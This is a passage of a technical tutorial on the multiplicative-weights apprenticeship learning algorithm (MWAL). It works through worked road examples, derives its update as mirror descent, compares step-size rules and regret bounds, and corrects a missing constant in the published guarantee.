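We can check the formula against the first round on the roads. With $\gamma = 0.9$, road A's per-step gaps of 0.4 and −0.2 are 4 and −2 in value units. The factor $\eta(1-\gamma)/4$ is about 0.00278, so the exponentials are $e^{-0.0111}$ and $e^{0.0056}$. Their shares of the total are 0.4958 and 0.5042, as before.

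The formula uses only the summed gaps, so the order of the policies does not affect the current weights. If the apprentice takes road A fifty times and then road B fifty times, the final weights are the same as if it had alternated between them.

The update compares the features' gaps with one another, not with zero. Suppose the apprentice is ahead of the expert by 0.3 on one feature and by 0.1 on another. The feature with the smaller lead gains weight, even though the apprentice is ahead on both. In general, a feature gains weight when its gap is smaller than roughly the average gap under the current weights.

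### Where the expert's data enter

For given weights, the best response in step 3 does not depend on the expert, because the expert's term is the same for every policy. The recordings first affect the algorithm in step 5, where they help determine the next weights. Over $t$ rounds they contribute $t\,\hat\mu_{E,i}$ to the closed form, and this term adds weight to the features on which the expert scores highly.

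Suppose a different expert averages 0.7 on speed and 0.4 on safety, while roads A and B stay the same. Road A's gaps are then +0.2 and −0.1, and road B's are −0.4 and +0.5. In the first round the weights are equal, roads A and B tie at 0.6 again, and we let the planner choose A. The update is half as large as before because A's two gaps differ by 0.3 instead of 0.6. Road B's gaps differ by 0.9, so one trip on B moves the weights three times as far as one trip on A, in the opposite direction.

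| Round | Speed weight | Road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | A |
| 2 | 0.4979 | B |
| 3 | 0.5042 | A |
| 4 | 0.5021 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 | A |

From round 5 the pattern repeats. After 100 rounds the apprentice has taken A 75 times and B 25 times, and its average gap is 0.05 on both features. This expert drives faster than the first one, and the apprentice takes the fast road more often in response, even though the planner never uses the expert's averages.

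Making the expert better by the same amount on every feature does not change the weights, the policies or the final mixture. Adding 0.05 to both of the expert's averages, for example, lowers all the gaps equally, and this common change cancels in the same way as the constant 2. Only the apprentice's margin over the expert shrinks. The original expert in the road example averages 0.5 on both features, so setting both averages to zero would have produced the same weights, policies and mixture. Syed and Schapire use this setting, $\mu_E = 0$, when they have no expert to observe.

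### The update as a compromise

So far the multiplication in step 6 may look like one arbitrary choice among many. It is also the exact solution to a small optimisation problem:

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\left\{\eta\, w\cdot x_t + \sum_i w(i)\ln\frac{w(i)}{w_t(i)}\right\}$$

The minimum is over all non-negative weights that sum to one. The first term is the apprentice's rescaled advantage in the last round, measured with weights $w$. The second is the relative entropy of $w$ to the previous weights, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The update therefore favors weights that lower the last policy's advantage, but penalizes moving away from the previous weights. The step size $\eta$ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the solution approaches putting all the weight on the worst feature, as a weight player who moves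 second would do.

To see that the multiplicative rule solves this problem, let $Z_t$ be the sum of $w_t(j)e^{-\eta x_t(j)}$ over all features. This is the number we divide by after the update, so the rule gives $w_t(i)e^{-\eta x_t(i)} = Z_t\,w_{t+1}(i)$. Moving the first term of the objective inside the logarithm then gives

$$\eta\, w\cdot x_t + \sum_i w(i)\ln\frac{w(i)}{w_t(i)} = \sum_i w(i)\ln\frac{w(i)}{w_{t+1}(i)} - \ln Z_t$$

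The term $\ln Z_t$ does not depend on $w$. The sum on the right is the relative entropy of $w$ to $w_{t+1}$, which reaches its minimum of zero when $w = w_{t+1}$.

After the first trip on road A, keeping the weights at 0.5 each gives an objective value of 0.05844. Moving all the weight to safety reduces the first term from 0.0584 to 0.0501 but adds a penalty of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. MWAL's weights give a value of 0.05840. The improvement is tiny because $\eta$ is small.

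This update is a mirror descent step. The gradient of the payoff $w\cdot x_t$ is $x_t$, so ordinary gradient descent would subtract $\eta x_t$ from the weights, which could make some of them negative. Mirror descent with relative entropy subtracts $\eta x_t$ from the logarithms of the weights and then exponentiates, which multiplies each weight by a positive factor. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) derives the rule this way and calls it exponentiated gradient. Other authors call it Hedge or exponential weights.

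Mirror descent gives a second reason for dividing by the sum. After the multiplication, the weights no longer add up to one, so the method has to bring them back to the set of allowed weightings. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), another textbook, shows that dividing by the sum gives the nearest allowed weighting when relative entropy measures the distance. With ordinary straight-line distance there is no such simple formula, but a short computation based on sorting finds the nearest weighting.

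*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) describes MWAL as a game between a policy player that plays best responses and a cost player that uses a special case of mirror descent. It also describes MWAL as minimising the largest absolute difference from the expert. This is accurate only if every feature also appears with its sign reversed, because otherwise MWAL does not penalise the apprentice for exceeding the expert on a feature.

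### The same weights from the whole history

The mirror descent problem uses only the last round and the previous weights. A second problem gives the same answer from the complete record:

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_{w}\left\{\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t} w\cdot x_s + \sum_i w(i)\ln w(i)\right\}$$

Without the last term, the weight player would put all the weight on the feature with the lowest total so far, a strategy called follow-the-leader. The weights can then change sharply from one round to the next. After the first trip on road A, follow-the-leader would move the safety weight from 0.5 to 1, whereas MWAL moves it to 0.5042. The last term, the negative entropy of the weights, is lowest when all the weights are equal, so adding it keeps them closer together. Such a term is called a regulariser, and the strategy that includes it is called follow-the-regularised-leader.

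The solution follows from the identity in the previous derivation. Negative entropy differs from the relative entropy to equal weights only by the constant $\ln k$, so the new problem is a single mirror descent step that starts from equal weights and covers all $t$ rounds at once. Its solution is proportional to $\exp(-\eta\sum_s x_s(i))$, the closed form we already have.

The two approaches can give different results for other regularisers. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* distinguishes a lazy version of mirror descent, which keeps a running point outside the allowed set and projects it only when a decision is due, from an agile version, which continues from the projected point. With linear payoffs, follow-the-regularised-leader always matches the lazy version. If the regulariser is entropy, it also matches the agile version, because projecting means dividing by a number that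 later cancels. The 2007 MWAL paper uses the lazy version, keeping the raw weights $W$ and normalising a copy of them, while Syed's thesis uses the agile version.

The equivalence also requires a fixed step size. If $\eta$ changes between rounds, mirror descent multiplies each round's payoffs by that round's step size, while follow-the-regularised-leader applies the latest step size to the whole sum. *Online Learning* notes that the usual bound for mirror descent with entropy becomes vacuous when the step size varies, and uses follow-the-regularised-leader to solve this problem. MWAL avoids it by fixing $T$, and therefore $\eta$, in advance.

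These derivations are newer ways of looking at an old algorithm. The analysis in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* already used relative entropy as its main tool. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) calls the regularisation view the modern one and says the analysis is not really different.

*Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) interprets the same step as a Bayesian update. The previous weights are the prior, $\beta^{x(i)}$ takes the place of the likelihood, and dividing by the sum gives the posterior. The same algebra applies to MWAL, but MWAL's weights are not beliefs about the true reward, because $x(i)$ measures how the apprentice's latest policy compared with the expert. A different policy would have produced different values from the same recordings.

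### Why a weight can always recover

Each round multiplies a weight by a positive factor between $\beta$ and 1, so the weight never reaches zero. With two features and $T = 100$, even the most lopsided possible gaps would leave the smaller weight at about 0.000015 after the last round.

This matters because multiplication cannot make a zero weight positive. If the road example started with all the weight on speed, the planner would take road A in every round. The apprentice would stay 0.2 behind the expert on safety, but the safety weight would remain zero. By contrast, gradient descent with straight-line projection can set a weight to exactly zero, but a later subtraction can make it positive again.

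A weight that starts low but above zero recovers slowly. Suppose the designer starts with 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety. Road A is the best response for the first 25 rounds, until the speed weight falls below one half, and then the roads alternate. Over 100 rounds the apprentice takes A 62 times and B 38 times. It gains 0.172 on speed but only 0.028 on safety. Equal starting weights would have given 0.1 on each.

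In a longer run, the initial imbalance matters less. With $T = 10{,}000$, the step size is smaller and the correction takes 231 rounds, but that is only 2.3% of the run. Unequal starting weights are therefore a poor way to express a firm belief about the reward. A designer who is sure that speed has a weight of at least 0.6 would have to exclude weightings that give it less, which changes the game being solved.

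## Choosing the step size

MWAL's formula for $\beta$ comes from a bound on the weight player's regret, measured in the rescaled gaps $x$. Syed shows that a weight player who starts from equal weights has an average regret over $T$ rounds of at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/\beta)-(1-\beta)}{1-\beta}+\frac{\ln k}{T(1-\beta)}$$

This regret limits how far the returned mixed policy can fall short of the game value, so a good $\beta$ makes the sum small.

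### Two costs that pull in opposite directions

The first term accounts for the harm done by reacting too strongly. The features that gain weight in one round may be those on which the next policy does well. For $\beta$ near 1 this term is about $\eta/2$, and it does not depend on $T$.

The second term, roughly $\ln k/(\eta T)$, comes from learning too slowly. The weights start out equal, but the best weighting in hindsight may put everything on one feature. The relative entropy between the two is then $\ln k$, and small steps take many rounds to close that gap.

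With two features and 100 rounds, the costs are as follows.

| $\beta$ | $\eta$ | Reacting too strongly | Learning too slowly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.386 | 0.014 | 0.400 |
| 0.8947 | 0.111 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.122 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.693 | 0.698 |

The exact minimum has no tidy formula, so Syed replaces the logarithm with something slightly larger, using $\ln(1/\beta)\le(1-\beta^2)/(2\beta)$. The first term is then at most $(1-\beta)/(2\beta)$. Now write $\beta = 1/(1+c)$. The first term becomes $c/2$, and since $1/(1-\beta) = 1+1/c$, the whole bound becomes

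$$\frac{c}{2}+\frac{\ln k}{cT}+\frac{\ln k}{T}$$

Only the first two parts depend on $c$. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at $c=\sqrt{2\ln k/T}$. This gives MWAL's $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$ and the bound

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{T}}+\frac{\ln k}{T}$$

For the 100 rounds on the three roads, the bound is 0.125. Multiplying by 4 to undo the rescaling gives 0.5 per step, five times the game value of 0.1, so the bound is too loose to be useful after 100 rounds. It falls to 0.1 per step after about 2,270 rounds. The actual regret in the 100-round run is only 0.00125 per step.

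Part of the slack comes from the proof. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the total regret by $\ln k/\eta+\eta T/8$. This bound is smallest at $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln k/T}$, about twice MWAL's step, where it equals $\sqrt{T\ln k/2}$, half the leading term of Syed's bound. The bound on regret per round is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the larger step gives the same guarantee in about a quarter as many rounds, each of which requires a full planning run. Many texts still use the smaller step. For example, the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) derive $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln k/T}$ and leave the tighter analysis as an exercise.

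### What happens at the extremes

As $\beta$ approaches 1, the weights stay equal. On the original roads, a planner that breaks ties in favour of road A then chooses road A in every round, so the apprentice stays 0.2 behind the expert on safety.

As $\beta$ approaches 0, the update turns into follow-the-leader, which is a best response to the average of the past policies. When both players use this rule, game theorists call it fictitious play. Syed cites Robinson's proof that both players' average strategies then converge to optimal ones, although the theorem gives no convergence rate. MWAL's planner responds to the current weights instead of their average, so the proof does not cover MWAL.

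The difference matters if we add a road C, with gaps over the expert of +0.16 on speed and +0.15 on safety. The planner picks C under equal weights, which leaves safety slightly behind speed. A weight player with $\beta$ near 0 then moves all the weight to safety, and the planner switches to road B. Speed is now behind, so all the weight moves to speed and the planner takes road A. From then on it alternates between B and A. The average gaps settle at about 0.1, whereas always taking C would give at least 0.15 on both features. With $\beta = 0.8947$, the weights move so little that the planner takes C in all 100 rounds.

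Keeping $\beta$ fixed as $T$ grows also leaves the bound looser than it needs to be. The second term vanishes, but the first stays at 0.057 for $\beta=0.8947$, whereas retuning $\beta$ for 10,000 rounds would reduce the whole bound to 0.012. De Rooij and colleagues' first experiment shows that the actual regret per round can also fail to vanish. It has two options, and after the first round the option with the lower total loss always incurs the next loss. Any fixed $\eta$ then adds the same regret in every round, about 0.12 for $\eta=1$ and 0.0125 for $\eta=0.1$, however long the game lasts.

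On the original roads, a fixed $\beta$ also leaves the average regret at 0.00125 forever, yet the mixture of A and B is exactly optimal after any even number of rounds. Low regret is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a good mixture.

### When the number of rounds is not known

MWAL's formula uses $T$, so $T$ must be set before the first round. A designer who wants to run the algorithm until the policies look good enough, or until the computing budget runs out, does not know $T$ in advance.

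The doubling trick is the simplest solution to this. The algorithm runs in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds, starting each block with equal weights and a step size suited to its length. The regret bounds of the blocks form a geometric series, so their total is at most about 2.41 times $\sqrt{T\ln k}$. Each restart discards the learned weights, although MWAL can keep the policies from earlier blocks in its mixture.

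A step size that shrinks gradually avoids the restarts. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, start from a bound that holds for any decreasing sequence of steps:

$$\text{total regret}\le\frac{\ln k}{\eta_T}+\frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t$$

With $\eta_t=2\sqrt{\ln k/t}$, each part is at most $\sqrt{T\ln k}/2$, so the total is at most $\sqrt{T\ln k}$ for every $T$. This is about 1.41 times the best bound for a known $T$. Because the step size varies, the weights must come from follow-the-regularised-leader, not mirror descent.

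Mourtada and Gaïffas recommend decreasing steps even when $T$ is known. In their example, one option always has loss 0 and all the others always have loss 1. The fixed step and the doubling trick have regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln k}$ because their steps are too small to exploit the difference. Decreasing steps start large and keep the regret below a constant. MWAL could meet a similar case if one feature, like the stars that the apprentice cannot collect, were always far behind the rest. But an optimal mixture usually brings the weighted features level, as on the roads, so no single feature stays far behind.

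### Steps that adapt to the payoffs

All the steps so far are tuned for the worst possible payoffs. AdaHedge, the method that de Rooij and colleagues propose, measures how much its own reactions are costing and sets the step accordingly. In each round it compares the weight player's actual payoff $w_t\cdot x_t$ with a smoothed version,

$$m_t=-\frac{1}{\eta_t}\ln\sum_i w_t(i)\,e^{-\eta_t x_t(i)}$$

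The difference $\delta_t = w_t\cdot x_t-m_t$ is never negative. It is small when the payoffs under the current weights are nearly equal. The total regret is at most $\ln k/\eta_T$ plus the sum of these differences, which are the same two costs as before, except that the algorithm can now observe one of them. AdaHedge keeps them in balance by setting

$$\eta_t=\frac{\ln k}{\delta_1+\dots+\delta_{t-1}}$$

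An earlier version, *Adaptive Hedge* (2011), halved the step at the start of each new block instead.

| Step size | Bound on total regret |
|---|---|
| Fixed, MWAL's formula | $\sqrt{2T\ln k}+\ln k$ |
| Fixed, $\sqrt{8\ln k/T}$ | $\sqrt{T\ln k/2}$ |
| Doubling trick | $2.41\sqrt{T\ln k}$ |
| Decreasing, $2\sqrt{\ln k/t}$ | $\sqrt{T\ln k}$ |
| AdaHedge | $2\sqrt{V_T\ln k}+\frac{4}{3}\ln k+2$ |

Here $V_T$ is the sum over rounds of the variance of the payoffs under that round's weights. It is at most $T/4$, so AdaHedge's leading term is never larger than the one for the decreasing steps. That term is much smaller when the payoffs are close together or the weights settle on one feature.

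On the original roads, AdaHedge sets $\eta$ to about 9.2 after the first trip on road A, 83 times MWAL's step, and gives safety a weight of 0.8. This second step is inversely proportional to $\delta_1$, so a smaller difference between the gaps makes the step proportionally larger, and safety would get the same weight if the gaps had differed by 0.01 instead of 0.6. Early weights can therefore swing widely even when the gaps barely differ. De Rooij and colleagues also describe a lasting version of the problem, in which a few difficult early rounds shrink the step, the smaller step makes the weights more even, and the more even weights then shrink it further.

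Two later methods, Squint and Adapt-ML-Prod, have second-order bounds, which replace $T$ with a sum of squared differences between the player's payoff and that of a single option. Mourtada and Gaïffas prove that such methods can keep regret of order $\ln k$ on some random sequences where decreasing step sizes still give regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln k}$.

The most recent work tries to remove the step size. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (Freund, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) analyses a rule that replaces the exponential with a function of the form $e^{r^2/2t}/\sqrt{t}$, where $r$ is the regret to one option and $t$ is an internal clock that advances with the observed variance. Once the cumulative variance $V$ exceeds $\ln k$, the regret to all but the best fraction $\varepsilon$ of the options is at most of order $\sqrt{V\ln(V/\varepsilon)}$. MWAL needs $\varepsilon = 1/k$, because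 the true reward might depend entirely on a single feature that a larger $\varepsilon$ would leave out.

The constants make this result hard to use in short runs. The clock starts at $512e^2B^2\ln k$, where $B$ is the range of the payoffs. With two features and $B=1$, the bound starts at about 156, but regret over 100 rounds cannot exceed 100. Freund and colleagues report that a concurrent method by Luo has no such starting period, but it needs a line search in each round.

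### Getting the range wrong

AdaHedge does not require the range of the payoffs in advance, but a fixed or decreasing step does. For payoffs between $-M$ and $M$, *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (Jonckheere, Mignacco and Stoltz, 2023) gives the decreasing step as $\frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\ln k/t}$ and the regret bound as $2M\sqrt{T\ln k}$.

MWAL's rescaling allows for per-step gaps between −2 and 2, a range of width 4, which is often far wider than necessary. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, each feature varies by at most 1/2, so every gap is between −1/2 and 1/2. The designer could replace the rescaling with $x = g + 1/2$, where $g$ is the per-step gap, and get the same guarantee in one sixteenth as many rounds.

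If the designer sets the range too narrow, some values of $x$ fall outside 0 to 1 and the proof of the bound fails. Suppose the designer assumes a width of 0.1 for the original roads, where the true width is 0.6, and uses MWAL's step size for 100 rounds. After a trip on road A, the speed weight drops from 0.5 to 0.34. The weight player's average regret is 0.048 per step, almost four times the bound of 0.0125 that the formula gives.

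A weaker bound survives. If $R$ is the assumed width and $r$ the true one, Hoeffding's inequality with the step $\sqrt{8\ln k/T}$ limits the average regret per step to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{8T}}\left(R+\frac{r^2}{R}\right)$$

This is smallest when $R=r$. Assuming a width ten times too large or ten times too small makes the bound about five times larger. Overestimating the range still leaves the designer with a true guarantee, but underestimating it makes the guarantee false, and the designer may not notice.

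Methods that learn the payoff range as they run usually have regret bounds with an extra term equal to the largest single payoff. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (Moulin, Esposito and van der Hoeven, 2025) shows that this term can be the largest part of the bound when payoffs are usually small but occasionally huge. Even if the average squared payoff stays below a constant, the extra term can reach order $\sqrt{kT}$. The paper's algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T\ln k}$ without needing the range in advance. MWAL avoids the problem as long as its features have fixed limits.

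### How much better could any step size do?

In the worst case, varying the step size gains little over the best fixed step. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* that for an even number of options and large $T$, the best fixed step has a worst-case regret of exactly $\sqrt{T\ln k/2}$, which matches the upper bound. No decreasing sequence of steps does better. Even if the player varies the step arbitrarily over time or draws it at random, an opponent can force at least two thirds of that regret.

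The opponent exploits both sources of loss in the original trade-off. It splits the options into two groups and rewards them alternately. The player keeps moving weight towards the group that has just done well, and loses each time because the opponent then rewards the other group. For the last $T^{3/4}$ rounds, the opponent rewards a single option, and the player loses because the weights take time to shift to it. A smaller step reduces the first loss and increases the second.

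The opponent in MWAL is a planner, which has less freedom because its policy must be a column of a fixed game matrix and optimal for the current weights. It easily produces the alternating pattern, as roads A and B show, but nothing in its objective favors the final run. As weight builds up on a feature where the apprentice does badly, the planner switches to policies that do well on that feature, if there are any. A lower bound that relies on an unrestricted opponent therefore does not necessarily apply to MWAL.

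Klein and Young, in *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms*, make the same point about an earlier lower bound by Freund and Schapire, and then prove one that does apply to planners. Their bound covers every algorithm that learns about the columns only by asking for a best response to a chosen weighting. For a game with payoffs of 0 and 1 whose value is not close to either, reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ can take on the order of

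$$\min\left(\frac{\ln k}{\varepsilon^2},\;k^{1/2-\delta},\;n\right)$$

requests, where $n$ is the number of columns and $\delta$ is any small positive constant. In their random games, every nearly optimal mixture contains many columns, and each request adds at most one.

So with many features, no choice of step size can improve on the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate in general. With few features, the middle term makes the lower bound very weak. At 10,000 features the bound is already below 100 requests, up to a constant factor, and for the driving simulator's three features the theorem gives no useful bound. Faster methods therefore remain possible when there are few features.

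### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update guesses that the next payoffs will resemble the latest ones. In its simplest form it counts the last round twice:

$$w_{t+1}(i)\propto\exp\left(-\eta\left(\sum_{s=1}^{t}x_s(i)+x_t(i)\right)\right)$$

If both players use such updates, their strategies change little between rounds, so the guesses are good. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) prove in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences* that the players then approach the solution of a zero-sum game at a rate of $(\ln T)/T$, compared with $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the ordinary update. *Let's be Honest* (2018) removes the logarithm with a variant whose step size depends on the largest payoff but not on $T$.

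*Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford, 2025) improves the rate again. It counts queries, each of which returns the payoff of every row and every column against the other player's current strategy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an accuracy of 0.01 takes 10,000 queries with multiplicative weights, 100 with optimistic updates and about 60 with the new method. MWAL could not make such a query directly, because the answer would list the payoff of every deterministic policy.

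Making only the weight player optimistic does not give these rates when the planner plays best responses. The planner can switch from road A to road B when the weights change by less than 0.005, so the last round predicts the next one poorly. On the original roads, the optimistic update is wrong every time. After a trip on A, it adds extra weight to safety and the planner takes the safe road. After a trip on B, it adds extra weight to speed and the planner takes the fast road. With MWAL's step size, the average regret settles at about 0.0038 per step, three times that of the ordinary update, although the mixture of roads is the same.

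Klein and Young's bound holds for any way of choosing the weights, including optimistic ones, so changing how the weights are chosen cannot be a general remedy. They point out that faster methods avoid the bound by optimising a curved objective in each round, rather than the linear one that a best response optimises. To do this in apprenticeship learning, the policy player would have to give up exact planning and change its policy gradually, for instance by penalising moves away from the previous policy.

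## From low regret to the guarantee against the expert

MWAL's weight player has low regret whatever policies the planner picks, and the planner plays a best response to every weighting. The mixture of all the planner's policies therefore comes close to the game value, which means it performs at least nearly as well as the expert.

### The regret bound

The weight player wants the apprentice to do badly, so a high rescaled gap counts as a loss for it. Its loss in round $t$ is $w_t\cdot x_t$. A player who used some fixed weighting $w$ throughout would have lost $w\cdot x_t$ instead. Syed proves the bound in the same way as *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*, by tracking the relative entropy from $w$ to the current weights:

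$$RE(w\,\|\,w_t)=\sum_i w(i)\ln\frac{w(i)}{w_t(i)}$$

1. Find how much the relative entropy changes in one round. The update sets $w_{t+1}(i)=w_t(i)\,\beta^{x_t(i)}/Z_t$, where $Z_t=\sum_j w_t(j)\,\beta^{x_t(j)}$. Subtracting one relative entropy from the other leaves

$$RE(w\,\|\,w_{t+1})-RE(w\,\|\,w_t)=\sum_i w(i)\ln\frac{w_t(i)}{w_{t+1}(i)}=\eta\,w\cdot x_t+\ln Z_t$$

2. Bound $Z_t$. Because $\beta^x$ is convex, $\beta^x\le 1-(1-\beta)x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Averaging this over the features gives $Z_t\le 1-(1-\beta)\,w_t\cdot x_t$. Since $\ln(1-z)\le -z$,

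$$RE(w\,\|\,w_{t+1})-RE(w\,\|\,w_t)\le \eta\,w\cdot x_t-(1-\beta)\,w_t\cdot x_t$$

3. Add up all $T$ rounds. The intermediate relative entropies cancel, leaving only the last minus the first. The last is at least zero. The first is at most $\ln k$, because the weights start out equal. Rearranging and dividing by $T(1-\beta)$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t w_t\cdot x_t\le\frac{\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac1T\sum_t w\cdot x_t+\frac{\ln k}{T(1-\beta)}$$

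4. Turn the factor $\eta/(1-\beta)$ into an added term. It is slightly more than 1, and the average loss of $w$ is at most 1, so the factor adds at most $\eta/(1-\beta)-1$. The result is the two-part regret bound from which Syed and Schapire chose $\beta$. With their choice, the average regret is at most

$$\Delta_T=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{T}}+\frac{\ln k}{T}$$

When $\beta$ is near 1, $\eta$ and $1-\beta$ are almost equal, so the inequality in step 2 implies that the current weights move closer to $w$ whenever they lose noticeably more than $w$ would have. Their distance from $w$ starts at no more than $\ln k$ and cannot fall below zero, so the total excess loss is bounded.

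We can check step 2 on the original three roads with $T=100$. Let $w$ put all its weight on safety. The relative entropy starts at $\ln 2\approx 0.6931$. The first trip on road A lowers it by 0.0083, and the inequality guarantees a fall of at least 0.0052. The trip on road B then raises it by 0.0083, and the inequality allows a rise of at most 0.0114.

Freund and Schapire reach the same bound by tracking the total of the raw weights $W$. The total starts at $k$, and each round multiplies it by at most $1-(1-\beta)\,w_t\cdot x_t$. The final total is at least the final raw weight of any single feature. Taking logarithms and using the same two inequalities gives the result of step 3. The relative-entropy version extends more easily to unequal starting weights, since we only need to replace $\ln k$ with the largest relative entropy from any weighting to the starting one.

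The proof holds for any numbers $x_t$ between 0 and 1, however they are produced, so the planner may use $w_t$ to choose a policy. The bound also holds if the program simulates the same policy in two rounds and gets slightly different feature expectations.

### From regret to the value of the mixture

Let $g_t$ be policy $\pi_t$'s list of feature gaps in value units, and let $\bar g$ be the average of these lists over the $T$ rounds. The returned mixture $\bar\psi$ draws each $\pi_t$ with probability $1/T$, so $\bar g$ is the mixture's list of gaps.

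Consider first what the planner earns. The optimal mixed policy $\psi^*$ is ahead of the expert by at least $v^*$ under every weighting, including $w_t$. Since $\pi_t$ is a best response to $w_t$, it does at least as well as $\psi^*$ does under those weights:

$$w_t\cdot g_t\ge v^*$$

The regret bound then limits how much lower the mixture can score under any other weighting. A regret of $\Delta_T$ in rescaled gaps is $4\Delta_T/(1-\gamma)$ in value, so for every $w$

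$$w\cdot\bar g\ge\frac1T\sum_t w_t\cdot g_t-\frac{4\Delta_T}{1-\gamma}\ge v^*-\frac{4\Delta_T}{1-\gamma}$$

The true weights $w^*$ are one of these weightings, and $w^*\cdot\bar g$ is the mixture's value minus the expert's. Therefore

$$V(\bar\psi)\ge V(\pi_E)+v^*-\frac{4\Delta_T}{1-\gamma}$$

Because $v^*$ is never negative, the apprentice falls short of the expert by at most the last term, which goes to zero as $T$ grows.

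This argument doesn't use the difficult half of the minimax theorem, which is needed only to show that $v^*\ge 0$. Freund and Schapire prove the theorem with the same kind of argument. Let $\bar w$ be the average of the weightings. No policy can earn more against $\bar w$ than the planner earned on average, because the planner responded optimally to each weighting separately. The planner's average is at most $v^*$ plus the regret. A weight player who moves first and plays $\bar w$ can therefore keep the policy player's payoff to nearly $v^*$, and to exactly $v^*$ in the limit.

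The planner need not give exact best responses either. If its own regret is $\rho$, its average payoff is at least $v^*-\rho$, so this adds only $\rho$ to the error. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same decomposition for a related game in which the policy player's payoff also includes a regularisation bonus. It points out that planning nearly optimally in each round keeps the policy player's regret small, and that methods that improve the policy gradually can also keep it small.

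### The missing factor of 4

The 4 comes from the rescaling $x=((1-\gamma)g+2)/4$. The constant 2 cancels when we compare two weightings, because both sets of weights sum to one. The difference in $x$ is then $(1-\gamma)/4$ times the difference in $g$, so converting the regret back to value multiplies it by $4/(1-\gamma)$.

Syed's thesis multiplies by only $1/(1-\gamma)$ at this point, although its game matrix includes the division by 4. The 2007 paper leaves its proof to an online supplement, but it states the same number of rounds as the thesis. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* (2019) handles payoffs between $-B$ and $B$ by adding $B$, dividing by $2B$, applying the regret bound and multiplying the result by $2B$. MWAL's per-step gaps lie between −2 and 2, so $B=2$ and the multiplier is 4.

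Without the 4, the inequality can fail. In one example, there are 1,000 features and two policies. The first policy copies the expert, and the second is 2 per step behind the expert on one feature and 0.4 ahead on each of the other 999. The game value is 0, because any use of the second policy leaves the apprentice behind on the bad feature. With $T=10{,}000$, the planner takes the second policy for the first 242 rounds, until the bad feature has gained enough weight, and then copies the expert. On the bad feature, the mixture ends up $2\times 242/10{,}000\approx 0.048$ per step behind the expert. This is more than the 0.038 allowed without the 4, but within the 0.151 allowed with it.

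To see what this does to the number of rounds, let $\varepsilon'$ be the part of the total error that regret may use up, and write $a=\varepsilon'(1-\gamma)$. Syed and Schapire require

$$T\ge\frac{9\ln k}{2a^2}$$

At the smallest such $T$, the first term of $\Delta_T$ is $2a/3$ and the second is $2a^2/9$. The second is at most $a/3$ whenever $a\le 3/2$, so $\Delta_T\le a$, as their proof requires. With the 4 included, we need $\Delta_T\le a/4$ instead. Replacing $a$ with $a/4$ multiplies the number of rounds by 16:

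$$T\ge\frac{72\ln k}{a^2}$$

The 1,000-feature example shows that the derivation needs the correction. It does not refute the published number of rounds, because for $T=10{,}000$ the published formula gives $a\approx 0.056$, more than the actual shortfall of 0.048.

The rate is unaffected, since the number of rounds still grows with $\ln k$, $1/\varepsilon'^2$ and $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) restates the guarantee without constants as $O(\log k/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2)$, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) quotes the same rate, so neither statement needs correcting.

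However, the 2008 paper also prints the update as $\beta$ raised to the unscaled gap. Each exponent then varies $4/(1-\gamma)$ times as much as in the 2007 version, or 40 times as much when $\gamma=0.9$. This has the same effect as setting the payoff range too narrow, so the proof above doesn't apply, and the weaker bound from Hoeffding's inequality grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ in value units instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Implementations of MWAL based on the 2008 paper should therefore restore the rescaling.

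### Adding the other errors

The argument so far assumes exact planning, exact feature expectations, a perfectly measured expert and a reward that is exactly linear. Syed and Schapire's main theorem drops all four assumptions. With the corrected number of rounds, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\bar\psi)\ge V(\pi_E)+v^*-\left(3\varepsilon'+2\varepsilon_H+\varepsilon_P+2\varepsilon_F+\frac{2\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

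Regret accounts for one of the three $\varepsilon'$, and chance variation in the expert's recordings accounts for the other two.

**Too few recordings.** The discounted total of one feature lies between $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. For an average over $m$ independent trajectories, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of an error of $\varepsilon'$ or more by $2\exp(-m(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2/2)$. The probability that at least one of the $k$ features has such an error is at most $k$ times this, a step known as the union bound. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ gives

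$$m\ge\frac{2\ln(2k/\delta)}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}$$

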